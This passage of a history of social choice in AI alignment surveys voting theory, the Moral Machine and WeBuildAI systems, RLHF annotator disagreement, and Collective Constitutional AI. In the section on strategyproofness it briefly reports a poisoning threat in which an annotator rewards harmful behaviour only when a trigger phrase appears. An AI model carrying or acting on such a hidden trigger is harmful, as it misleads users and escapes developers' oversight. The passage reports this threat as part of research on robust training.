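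Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal machine must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine has since observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the cake looks red, their weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice everything is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, so the machine gives Alice the whole cake. The machine must also use each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person. If everyone has the same beliefs, the multipliers are equal and the relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

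The proof starts from the fact that the machine can choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal pair therefore maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities, calculated before the machine observes anything. Each person's expected utility is an average over everything the machine might observe, weighted by that person's probabilities. So when the machine has to act on a particular observation, each person's starting weight is multiplied by the probability that person assigned to that observation.

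Small differences in accuracy can eventually give one person nearly all the weight. If Alice gives rain a 60 per cent chance every day and Bob gives it 40 per cent, then after ten wet days in a row Alice's weight is about 58 times Bob's. Critch and Russell restated the result in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) for a simpler case in which Alice and Bob disagree about the colour of the cake. Russell later included the result in *Human Compatible*.

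The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. It also does not determine the starting weights. Critch points out that ignoring Bob completely is Pareto-optimal, so the parties still have to bargain over the weights, and they may exaggerate their beliefs or needs when they do.

The economist Philippe Mongin had already questioned such agreements, which he called spurious unanimity. Alice and Bob both accept the bet only because their beliefs contradict each other. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while splitting the cake produces 40. Critch's theorem therefore works better as advice to parties who might otherwise refuse to cooperate than as an account of what is good for them.

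### Writers who named social choice

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, published online in 2017 and in print in 2020, the researcher Seth Baum argued that society has no single aggregate view for an AI to discover, because the result depends on three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). He held that designers must make these decisions at the outset and can't leave them to the AI. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's plan to let the starting process choose its own replacement, since the choice may depend on who took part and how the AI combined their views. Baum also noted that other approaches to machine ethics face similar questions, such as whether to count future generations, and thought these questions mattered more than whether to use social choice at all.

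Mahendra Prasad's *Social Choice and the Value Alignment Problem* (2018) bases its argument on the impossibility theorems of social choice theory. Arrow's theorem applies to an AI that has to combine many people's rankings into one, just as it applies to a parliament, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that people can have reason to misreport their preferences to it. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the theorems show that no suitable rule exists. Prasad's argument is strongest against designers who collect only rankings or comparisons, and weaker against Yudkowsky and Russell.

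Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, used theorems from population ethics, which studies choices that affect how many people will exist. He presented them in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018). Many of these theorems developed from a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose an AI has to rank three possible worlds:

| World | People | Well-being of each |
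|---|---|---|
| First | 1 million | 100 |
| Second | the same 1 million, and 999 million others | 101 for the first group, 1 for the others |
| Third | the same 1,000 million | 2 |

The second world seems better than the first, because the original people gain and everyone else has a life worth living. The third seems better than the second, because it is equal and its total well-being is almost twice as high. Yet many people would say that the first is better than the third, where every life is barely worth living. One person could hold all three judgements, even though they form a cycle. Ranking the worlds by total well-being avoids the cycle but puts the third world first, which many people find unacceptable.

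Eckersley concluded that an AI making important decisions about people's lives should not maximise a single objective function. It could instead leave some outcomes unranked, or spread its confidence over several complete rankings. He proved lower bounds on how uncertain such a system must be. In the example, every complete ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, so the AI must give at least one of them at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Doyle and Wellman had likewise suggested that a program could leave the hardest conflicts between default rules unresolved. This works if the AI can refer the decision to people, but not if it has to act at once.

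Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, doubted that preferences were the right thing to combine. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he pointed out that preferences may be ill-informed, and that satisfying them may harm the people who hold them or others. He also thought that people would go on disagreeing about morality. Designers should therefore look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, not for the true morality. He discussed three ways to find them:

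- Look for principles that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights.
- Ask what people would choose from behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society.
- Combine people's views by a democratic method, such as voting or public discussion.

Gabriel kept social choice as one possible way of choosing principles. If the principles include rights, choosing them this way could protect minorities better than adding up preferences in each case. But majority votes among three principles can form a cycle, just as votes among three candidates can, so voting on principles instead of individual cases doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem.

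### Learning how 1.3 million people would vote

Researchers in computational social choice accepted that no one could specify the correct ethical principles and tried to build a system anyway. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, credit Greene and colleagues with first connecting computational social choice to ethical decision making in a 2016 position paper. They also cite Conitzer and colleagues, who suggested letting models of people's moral values vote. Procaccia was on the team that put this into practice.

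Their data came from Moral Machine, a website about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Each question shows two possible outcomes, and the user chooses which group of people or animals should die. The researchers had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. They described each outcome with 23 numbers, including how many women, doctors or dogs would die, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

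The system first learns a weight for each of the 23 features from each voter's answers. An outcome's score for that voter is the sum of its features multiplied by the voter's weights. The model assumes that the voter's actual utility is this score plus random noise, which follows a normal distribution. The chance that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is therefore:

P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(score of *x* − score of *z*)

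Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which is closely related to Bradley–Terry. The system then averages all 1.3 million sets of weights into one. When a car has to choose between outcomes, it uses the average weights to calculate each outcome's score and picks the outcome with the highest, which takes almost no time.

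Noothigattu and colleagues proved that most voting rules would make the same choice as the last step, even though that step doesn't look like voting. Their proof uses a property called swap-dominance. An alternative *a* swap-dominates *b* if every ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged. Neither A nor B swap-dominates the other in the five-voter profile where three voters rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. A fails because two voters rank B over C over A and none ranks A over C over B, and B fails because three rank A over B over C and none ranks B over A over C. Copeland and Borda can therefore disagree about a profile like this one, and here they choose different winners.

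If one alternative swap-dominates all the others, it must be among the winners under any rule that treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike, and never penalises an alternative for moving up a ballot. Borda, Copeland and plurality are all such rules. Suppose *a* swap-dominates the others, but *b* wins and *a* loses. On the extra ballots that favour *a*, one could move *b* up to just below *a*, and then move *a* down to *b*'s old place. These changes can't make *b* lose or *a* win. But they produce the original profile with the two names exchanged, so *a* should win, which is a contradiction.

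Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, an alternative with a higher score always swap-dominates one with a lower score. Borda and Copeland choices also stay consistent under this model when alternatives are removed, though in general they may not. The averaged model can't produce the five-voter profile in which Borda's winner changes from B to A if C drops out.

The theorem is correct, but it depends heavily on the averaging. Once the system has a single set of weights, it treats all remaining disagreement as random variation around one shared opinion. Majority cycles then can't occur, and the classical reasons for choosing one voting rule over another disappear. Real groups that want opposite things may not fit this model. Researchers later faced the same problem with the reward models used to train language models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice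 Perspectives* that these reward models treat conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth.

Averaging also gives more influence to people whose answers follow a clear pattern, because the model treats consistency as strength of preference. Suppose a car has to choose between two outcomes, and the model gives one voter a 95 per cent chance of preferring the first and each of five other voters a 60 per cent chance of preferring the second. The score differences are about 1.64 for the first voter and −0.25 for each of the others, so the first outcome wins by 1.64 to 1.27. It wins even though five of the six voters are more likely to prefer the second outcome and the average probability of preferring the first is only 49 per cent.

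Noothigattu and colleagues made a similar criticism of a system by Freedman and colleagues, which used 289 online workers' answers to break ties between patients waiting for kidneys. They noted that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, the young patient isn't necessarily worth nine times as much to society.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step on 3,000 artificial dilemmas. They compared its choice with the winner under Borda's rule, using rankings drawn from the separate voter models. The choices matched 98.2 per cent of the time with two alternatives and 95.1 per cent with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with consulting every model, which would take far too long in an emergency. But the test doesn't measure how often the system would agree with the voters themselves, since nobody knows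 how 1.3 million people would vote on a new dilemma.

Their experiments with simulated voters suggest that learning the individual models is the harder step. With ten features and five alternatives, the method picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 per cent with 100. With twenty features, 30 comparisons gave only 74.6 per cent. Moral Machine has 23 features and about 14 comparisons per voter. The simulations used only 20 voters, though, and errors in individual models may partly cancel in a much larger group. Kim and colleagues later improved predictions on the Moral Machine data by assuming that people's weights come from a common distribution, which let each person's model also draw on other people's answers.

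### Virtual democracy at a food charity

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries. For each donation, its staff had to choose among hundreds of possible recipients. Choosing the nearest one saves the volunteer time, but another may serve poorer people or may not have received anything for weeks.

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, including Noothigattu and Procaccia, built a system for these decisions and described it in *WeBuildAI* (2019). The voters were a few dozen staff members, donors, volunteers and representatives of recipient organisations. They compared pairs of possible recipients described by features such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. Many answered up to 100 questions, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted about 90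 per cent of people's comparisons correctly. Participants could also write explicit rules and choose which kind of model represented them better.

For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and Borda's rule combined the rankings into a short list for the staff. Because there were so few voters, the system didn't need to average the models first. The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, giving 46 per cent of the total weight to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipients, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. When Lee and colleagues applied the system to past donations, it sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making journeys longer.

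Anson Kahng and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for using Borda in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019). They use "virtual democracy" to mean letting models of people vote. Because the models make mistakes, Kahng and colleagues looked for a voting rule that would usually give the same result on predicted rankings as on true ones. They assumed that a model is more likely to misorder two alternatives if the voter ranks them close together.

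An example shows why this matters. Suppose 55 voters rank A over B over C, and 45 rank B over C over A. The models reverse neighbouring alternatives a third of the time, and a voter's first and last choices a quarter of the time. On average, this gives:

| | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55 to 45 | 48 to 52 |
| Borda totals for A, B and C | 110, 145, 45 | 104, 119, 77 |

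The majority for A disappears because A's supporters rank B just below A, while B's supporters put A last. The models therefore mispredict A's supporters more often. Adding more voters in the same proportions only makes the wrong result more certain. Borda elects B in both cases. Kahng and colleagues proved that Borda is robust to errors of this kind when the true totals are far enough apart. They also proved that rules which always follow the majority ranking when there is no cycle, including Copeland and Kemeny, are not robust.

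In Borda's and Condorcet's examples, voters filled in their own ballots, so this result adds a new consideration to their dispute. It doesn't settle the dispute, because Borda's rule reliably elects B here even though a true majority prefers A.

### Objections to voting on ethics

The most common objection is that a majority can be wrong about ethics. Noothigattu and colleagues replied that their system would use a vote only when the car had no technical way left to avoid the accident and no legal rule settled the matter. Designers could also add ethical principles over time and use the vote only where those principles give no answer. Conitzer and colleagues argued that combining many people's views may cancel out individual moral mistakes. Like Condorcet's jury theorem, this argument requires the mistakes to be largely independent, so combining views would not correct a prejudice that most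 voters share.

The choice of questions matters too. Moral Machine described victims by gender, age, fitness and profession, and asked users to choose between them. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving said that cars must never choose victims by personal features such as age or gender. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that most people wanted cars to treat everyone equally if the survey offered that option. Noothigattu and colleagues accepted that their features were contentious. In *The Dark Side of the "Moral Machine"* (2021), the philosopher Hubert Etienne argued more broadly that methods from computational social choice are unsuitable for such moral decisions. These criticisms apply less to the food charity, because its voters knew the work and had a stake in the outcome, and its staff made the final decision.

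*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines how averaging voters' weights affects minorities. Suppose 70 voters care only about one feature, 30 care only about another, and everyone's weights have the same size. The averaged weights are 0.7 and 0.3. If disputes are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority wins about 26 per cent of them, less than its 30 per cent share of the voters. If the two groups' weights are nearly opposite, at an angle of 150 degrees, the minority wins only about 13 per cent.

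The majority can do even better by lying. If its members pretend to dislike the minority's feature, with reported weights of 0.90 and −0.43, the second average becomes zero and the majority wins every dispute. The minority can respond by changing its own reports, and the process may never settle, but the paper proves that if it does, the majority wins every dispute. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) defends the general approach, showing that many well-known rules also choose well under other definitions of dominance, including one based on majorities, but it also calls for protection against people who lie or vote several times. One possible remedy is to pick one voter's model at random for each decision. This would give the minority its 30 per cent and remove any reason to lie, but it would also make who lives and who dies depend partly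 on chance.

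## 2023 to 2025: the calls to base AI alignment on social choice

The few dozen people who voted on food deliveries in Pittsburgh knew what their votes were for, and they had decided how much each group's votes should count. By 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were using RLHF to train chatbots for millions of people. Hired annotators compared responses, and a single reward model shaped how a chatbot answered everyone. Unlike the Pittsburgh voters, users had little say in who the annotators were or how the companies settled disagreements among annotators.

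### Disagreement among annotators

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) collected what developers had published about their annotators. OpenAI had reported that about half were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34. It had also selected annotators for agreeing with its researchers. Anthropic had reported a group that was 68 per cent white, drawn from an initial pool that was 82 per cent white.

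Casper and colleagues thought developers could find more representative annotators without abandoning RLHF. But they classed disagreement as a fundamental limitation, because a single reward function can't represent a diverse society. In published studies, annotators agreed with one another or with researchers 63 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing between two outputs at random. The standard method treats disagreement as noise, so the majority wins when people really want different things.

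Training can enlarge the majority's advantage. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer one answer and 40 per cent prefer another. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these comparisons scores the more popular answer higher by ln 1.5. In Halpern and colleagues' formula for idealised training, this difference multiplies the odds of the popular answer by 1.5 to the power *β*, where *β* is the strength of the training. If the model gave both answers equally often at the start and *β* is 10, it ends up giving the popular one 98 per cent of the time.

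Comparisons also don't record how strongly an annotator prefers one output to another. Casper and colleagues imagine an annotator who always values one type of output at 1, and values another at 10 in 40 per cent of cases but mistakenly at 0 in the rest. The first type wins most comparisons, although the second averages 4. In a short passage on social choice, they suggest modelling annotators separately, or combining their preferences with more sophisticated methods such as Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system.

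### Mishra's argument from Arrow

In October 2023, Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* used theorems by Arrow and Sen to argue that even perfectly representative annotators would not solve the problem.

Mishra uses an example to show that the output annotators collectively prefer depends on the voting rule. Suppose 30 per cent of annotators rank three outputs X over Y over Z, 45 per cent rank them Y over Z over X, and 25 per cent rank them Z over X over Y. Y wins under plurality, but if Z is eliminated and its votes go to X, X beats Y by 55 to 45. Mishra's paper swaps these two winners. He concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule developers can use to train a model while treating all annotators equally. Two companies with identical annotators could therefore produce different models, so he recommends that developers publish their voting rules or agree on a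 common one.

Publishing the rule is a sensible recommendation, but Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent equal treatment. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all treat voters alike, and each violates one of Arrow's other conditions. With enough comparisons and a reward model that can give each output any score, RLHF ranks outputs as the Borda rule would. In that idealised case, it meets four of the five conditions:

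| Arrow's condition | Idealised RLHF |
|---|---|
| Accepts every profile | Met, if training keeps scores finite |
| Returns a ranking without cycles | Met, because each output gets one score |
| Unanimity | Met |
| No dictator | Met, if the comparisons come from several people with equal influence |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Violated, because comparisons with other outputs affect the scores |

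Real training may not produce even the Borda ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), by Luise Ge and colleagues, points out that a reward model restricted to weighted sums of an output's features can't always reproduce it. The ranking also depends on how developers collect comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single annotator labels each comparison.

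Violating independence is a practical problem because the choice of outputs to compare can change which ones score best. But Arrow's theorem is no reason to prefer an unexamined rule to a carefully chosen one. It also doesn't measure how often a rule breaks a condition, and a rule that fails in rare profiles may be much better than one that fails in common ones.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Mishra's other argument uses Sen's liberal paradox, which Doyle and Wellman had adapted to criteria for choosing beliefs. Sen showed that no rule can accept every combination of individual preferences, respect unanimity, and give each of at least two people the final say over even one private matter. His example of a private matter was whether one's own walls should be pink or white.

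A chatbot can create the same conflict as Sen's best-known example, which involved two people and a scandalous novel. Suppose the chatbot can send crude jokes to Ann, to Ben or to neither. Ann dislikes the jokes, but would rather receive them herself than let Ben enjoy them. Ben likes them, but would most enjoy having them sent to Ann.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Neither gets them | Ann gets them |
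| Second choice | Ann gets them | Ben gets them |
| Third choice | Ben gets them | Neither gets them |

If Ann has the final say between receiving the jokes and nobody receiving them, the chatbot can't send them to her, because she would rather nobody received them. If Ben has the final say between receiving them and nobody receiving them, the chatbot can't withhold them from both, because he would rather receive them. Both would rather the chatbot sent them to Ann than to Ben, so unanimity rules out sending them to Ben, and no option remains.

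Mishra's example of two annotators doesn't produce a conflict. They rank the statements that a political party is fascist, that it is not fascist, and that its agenda is complicated. The first ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the second ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra lets the second annotator's preferences decide, which selects "not fascist". No other statement is unanimously preferred to it, so it satisfies every condition. How a shared model describes a party is also hardly a private matter. His example of a student who doesn't want to encounter language they consider racist fits the theorem better.

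Mishra concluded that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and that developers should build models for particular groups. Sen's theorem doesn't show either. It shows that no rule can meet the conditions in every possible profile, which is a much weaker claim than that every model is misaligned with every user. Separate models wouldn't help Ann and Ben, because their conflict comes from preferences about each other's messages. A developer could give each of them control over their own messages by ignoring those preferences, much as Harsanyi and Russell were inclined to ignore wishes for others to suffer. This would violate unanimity, but probably in a case where few people would object.

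### Translating elections into reward modelling

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, also rejected the view that Arrow's theorem makes public input hopeless, since different decisions call for different conditions. They were more concerned that results about elections might not carry over to RLHF at all:

| | Election | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A fixed, finite list | An unlimited range of prompts and responses |
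| Voters | A fixed group, who usually rank every alternative | A possibly unrepresentative sample, who each compare a few |
| Result | One or more winners | A score for every alternative, including unseen ones |
| Usual test | Conditions such as unanimity, or distortion | Accuracy on new prompts and responses |

They argued that RLHF research had focused almost entirely on predicting scores for unseen outputs and neglected how to combine people's preferences. To study both together, they described each prompt and response by a list of numerical features and each person by a list of weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues had done for car accidents. This let them restate the classical conditions. Under their version of unanimity, if every person scores one output above another by more than some margin *ε*, the reward model must do so too.

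Their version of Condorcet consistency requires the same thing when the average difference between people's scores exceeds *ε*. This differs considerably from Condorcet's idea. If three people score A above B by 1 point and two score B above A by 4, the average favours B by 1, so B must win although a majority prefers A. The condition concerns total welfare and requires utilities to be comparable between people, an assumption Arrow rejected. A reward model that averages everyone's weights satisfies both conditions, even though averaging disadvantages minorities.

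Dai and Fleisig considered strategyproofness less urgent in RLHF because it involves so many alternatives and produces a set of scores. They cited research in which about 10 per cent of participants had to coordinate to change a simpler model's output substantially. Casper and colleagues described a more targeted threat, in which an annotator could reward harmful behaviour only when a certain phrase appears. A similar attack on another training method had worked with very few examples.

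Dai and Fleisig put more emphasis on distortion, the worst-case loss from limited information. For instance, someone may prefer longer answers and answers without gender stereotypes, but care much more about avoiding stereotypes. Their comparisons between answers may not show that difference. Dai and Fleisig therefore suggested judging a reward model by the worst result consistent with the annotations.

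### The Berkeley workshop

In December 2023, researchers met in Berkeley for a workshop called Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who worked on reward models, attended. He later wrote in Interconnects' *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment* that he "had no idea there were entire subfields of economics" about problems he was trying to solve. Dai and Fleisig list a 2023 paper by Lambert and colleagues among those that had suggested using social choice to analyse RLHF, so he had probably met the term without knowing how much research it covered.

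The position paper that drew on the workshop, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024), had twelve authors, including Lambert, and appeared at the machine learning conference ICML. It describes the same gap from the social choice side. Many researchers in computational social choice belonged to the AI community, but few had worked on aligning modern AI systems. The paper discusses who should give feedback, in what form, and how developers should combine it.

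In principle, everyone a system affects should count. Since developers can't ask everyone, Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting a representative group, as citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect or appoint representatives. Developers had mostly recruited annotators through online labour platforms and contractors.

Feedback should be natural to give, informative, and usable in training. Open-ended comments are natural and informative but hard to train on with current methods. Asking people to sort outputs alphabetically would produce usable feedback with little effort, but it would reveal nothing about their values. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people choose a feedback format and having a language model convert their answers into ratings.

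Their main proposal for combining feedback is "reinforcement learning from collective human feedback". In the simplest version, a jury ranks the same set of outputs, a voting rule turns the jurors' rankings into one, and the reward model learns from that collective ranking. The developer then has to choose a voting rule openly. Conitzer and colleagues show how much this choice can matter with 23 voters:

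| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A over B over C |
| 4 | A over C over B |
| 9 | B over C over A |
| 4 | C over A over B |
| 2 | C over B over A |

Borda elects C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, which is single transferable vote for one seat, C drops out and A beats B by 12 to 11. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ranked Pairs discards the narrowest of these majorities, A's over B, and elects B.

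Juries would be expensive, because with ten jurors per prompt, the same number of rankings covers only a tenth as many prompts. Casper and colleagues list the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as another fundamental limitation. In a cheaper version, a model predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an output. Developers could then simulate a representative population and combine the predicted ratings. The chatbot could also hold a simulated vote before each reply, and either return the winning answer or list several typical ones.

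This resembles the food charity's virtual democracy, except that these models could stand for people who had never taken part. The charity's models represented people who had answered questions and could object to the results. Conitzer and colleagues hope the simulations will be accurate if the evaluators, prompts and responses come from the same distribution as the training data, which is hard to ensure for a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

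They also considered which classical conditions matter most, and thought independence of clones especially relevant because a chatbot often produces several nearly identical answers. Unlike Dai and Fleisig, they took strategic feedback seriously. Suppose someone thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 this person wants, but leaves the median at 6.

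They suggested that equal votes may not always suit AI training, because some annotators have more experience than others. The voters can also be ethical principles instead of people. In one design, each principle ranks the possible outputs and a voting rule combines the rankings, much as Doyle treated default rules as voters in 1988.

Conitzer and colleagues expected these methods to make AI systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted. They offered designs and arguments but no experiments, and the claim about accuracy depends on assumptions like those of Condorcet's jury theorem.

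### Objections to combining preferences

Some critics thought preferences were the wrong thing to combine. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues pointed out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that annotators usually answer a narrow question, such as which response follows the instructions better. An annotator might enjoy the lower-rated response more. The answers are therefore judgements about how well an output meets a standard, and adding them up doesn't measure anyone's welfare.

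Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also questioned the use of Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up people's utilities. The theorem assumes that everyone can rank all possible outcomes and gambles between them, which people often can't do. Someone choosing between two careers may find neither better without thinking them equally good, and a good assistant would help that person make an informed choice instead of calculating the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted each AI system to follow norms that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on.

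Their point about annotators' questions is persuasive, and it partly defends ordinary RLHF. When annotators judge whether a summary is accurate, some disagreement is error, and pooling the answers makes sense. The defence is weaker when they judge whether an answer is harmful, because they may disagree about what counts as harm. Negotiating the norms doesn't avoid social choice. If the participants can't all agree, they need a rule to decide, and List and Pettit's theorem limits the rules that can combine judgements on connected questions. Conitzer and colleagues had already included judgements and principles among what social choice methods can combine, so the dispute is mostly about what to ask people.

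Gabriel had already proposed basing alignment on fair principles instead of preferences. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling presented alignment as the fair treatment of claims. Unlike a preference, a claim needs a reason that others can assess. Someone who wants a chatbot not to reveal their home address has a strong claim, even if thousands of strangers would like to know it. Counting preferences could favor the strangers. Treating claims fairly avoids this, but people may disagree about how strong a claim is, and someone has to settle those disagreements.

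Other researchers questioned the need for a single collective answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. Suppose 70 per cent of a population gives one reasonable answer to a contested question and 30 per cent gives another:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents both answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society considers acceptable.
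- A steerable model answers from whichever perspective it is asked to adopt.
- A distributional model gives the more common answer 70 per cent of the time.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism, because a personalised model adapts to one user's values.

Conitzer and colleagues compare using separate AI systems to a dinner party splitting up because its members want different restaurants. But a national government may need one system for everyone, and systems with different goals may conflict. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

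Dai and Fleisig distinguish preferences that a system can satisfy separately for each user from judgements that must apply to everyone. Each user can choose a writing style, but a rule against helping with crimes is useless if users can switch it off. An Overton pluralistic model also depends on someone deciding which answers are reasonable. Pluralism therefore reduces the number of collective decisions, but some of the most contested ones must still be made.

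### Reception

Ge and colleagues cite nine independent papers connecting social choice with RLHF that appeared while they were working on their own paper, from September 2023 to May 2024. Three were position papers without technical results.

The position papers soon became standard references for more technical work. *Representative Social Choice* (2024), by Qiu, cites Conitzer and colleagues. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) cites Conitzer and colleagues, Ge and colleagues, Dai and Fleisig, and Mishra as earlier work that treats alignment as a social choice problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites the papers by Dai and Fleisig and by Conitzer and colleagues. By 2026 there was enough research for Halpern and colleagues to survey it, and Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) included a section on social choice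 and whose preferences count.

These citations show that researchers took up the idea, but not that developers changed how they train models. Mishra observed in 2023 that developers such as OpenAI did not report voting rules in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing and safety. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) still described RLHF as the standard approach for leading models and said that it "largely sidesteps" the question of how to reconcile people's preferences. Developers showed more interest in who should give input. Conitzer and colleagues cited work at Anthropic and OpenAI on public input as a more principled way to write a model's rules.

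## 2023 onward: public input into the rules for AI models

In RLHF, disagreements between annotators are spread across thousands of separate comparisons that few outsiders see. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, replaces many of these comparisons with a constitution, a written set of principles. As Fortune (2026) describes it, the model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own responses during training. A model also does some of the annotators' work, comparing pairs of responses according to an instruction such as "choose the response that is most respectful". People who want a say in the model's behaviour can then argue about a text, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues is much easier for the public to understand and debate than the choices of hired workers. But someone still has to decide what goes into the text. Halpern and colleagues note that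 a constitution is itself the product of combining preferences, and that someone has to use discretion when its principles conflict.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for an AI chatbot, then trained a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step and lists many of the decisions that staff had to make.

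A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which its tools could not track. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They expected the filter to cause little bias because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but that leaves a large minority whom the filter may have excluded.

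Participants voted on statements in Polis and could add their own after casting 30 votes. Staff wrote the first 21 statements as examples of what was usable, basing seven on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Staff removed statements that were duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or unintelligible, and reworded others, which left 275. One of the removed statements would have had the AI report illegal activity. Staff removed it for a technical reason, because changing a constitution doesn't give a model any way to contact the police, but this also kept participants from voting on a contentious question.

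Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by the product of the two groups' rates of agreement, Polis's usual measure of consensus. To set a cut-off, they counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took public statements from the top of the ranking until they had the same number. The agreement a statement needed therefore depended on the length of Anthropic's constitution, and the cut-off came to 0.723, just above the median of 0.70. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length because they had not adapted the training method.

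A statement that both groups like equally needs 85 per cent agreement in each to pass. One with 99 per cent agreement in the large group and 60 per cent in the small one scores 0.59 and fails. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, which understates how well it protects a group that Polis has identified. A minority spread across both groups has less protection. If 10 per cent of each group objects to a statement and everyone else agrees, it scores 0.81 and passes.

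The high cut-off also makes contradictions less likely. Anthropic gives an example of two conflicting public statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. A statement passes only if at least 72.3 per cent of each group agrees with it. If everyone votes on every statement, at least 16.9 per cent must agree with all of any three that pass, so the three can't contradict one another unless those voters contradict themselves. This reasoning fails for four or more statements, and participants didn't vote on everything, casting fewer than 40 votes each on average. Principles that don't contradict one another can still conflict when applied, since the friendliest response may not be the most objective one. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

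Three people then merged similar statements by hand and settled disagreements by discussion. This in effect removed clones, which matter because an idea that appears in several principles has more influence on training. Anthropic's constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless". Staff then turned each statement into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Huang and colleagues mention an alternative, which would have left less to staff, of keeping every statement and letting its votes determine how often training uses it.

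The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Human raters compared the models' answers, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
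|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

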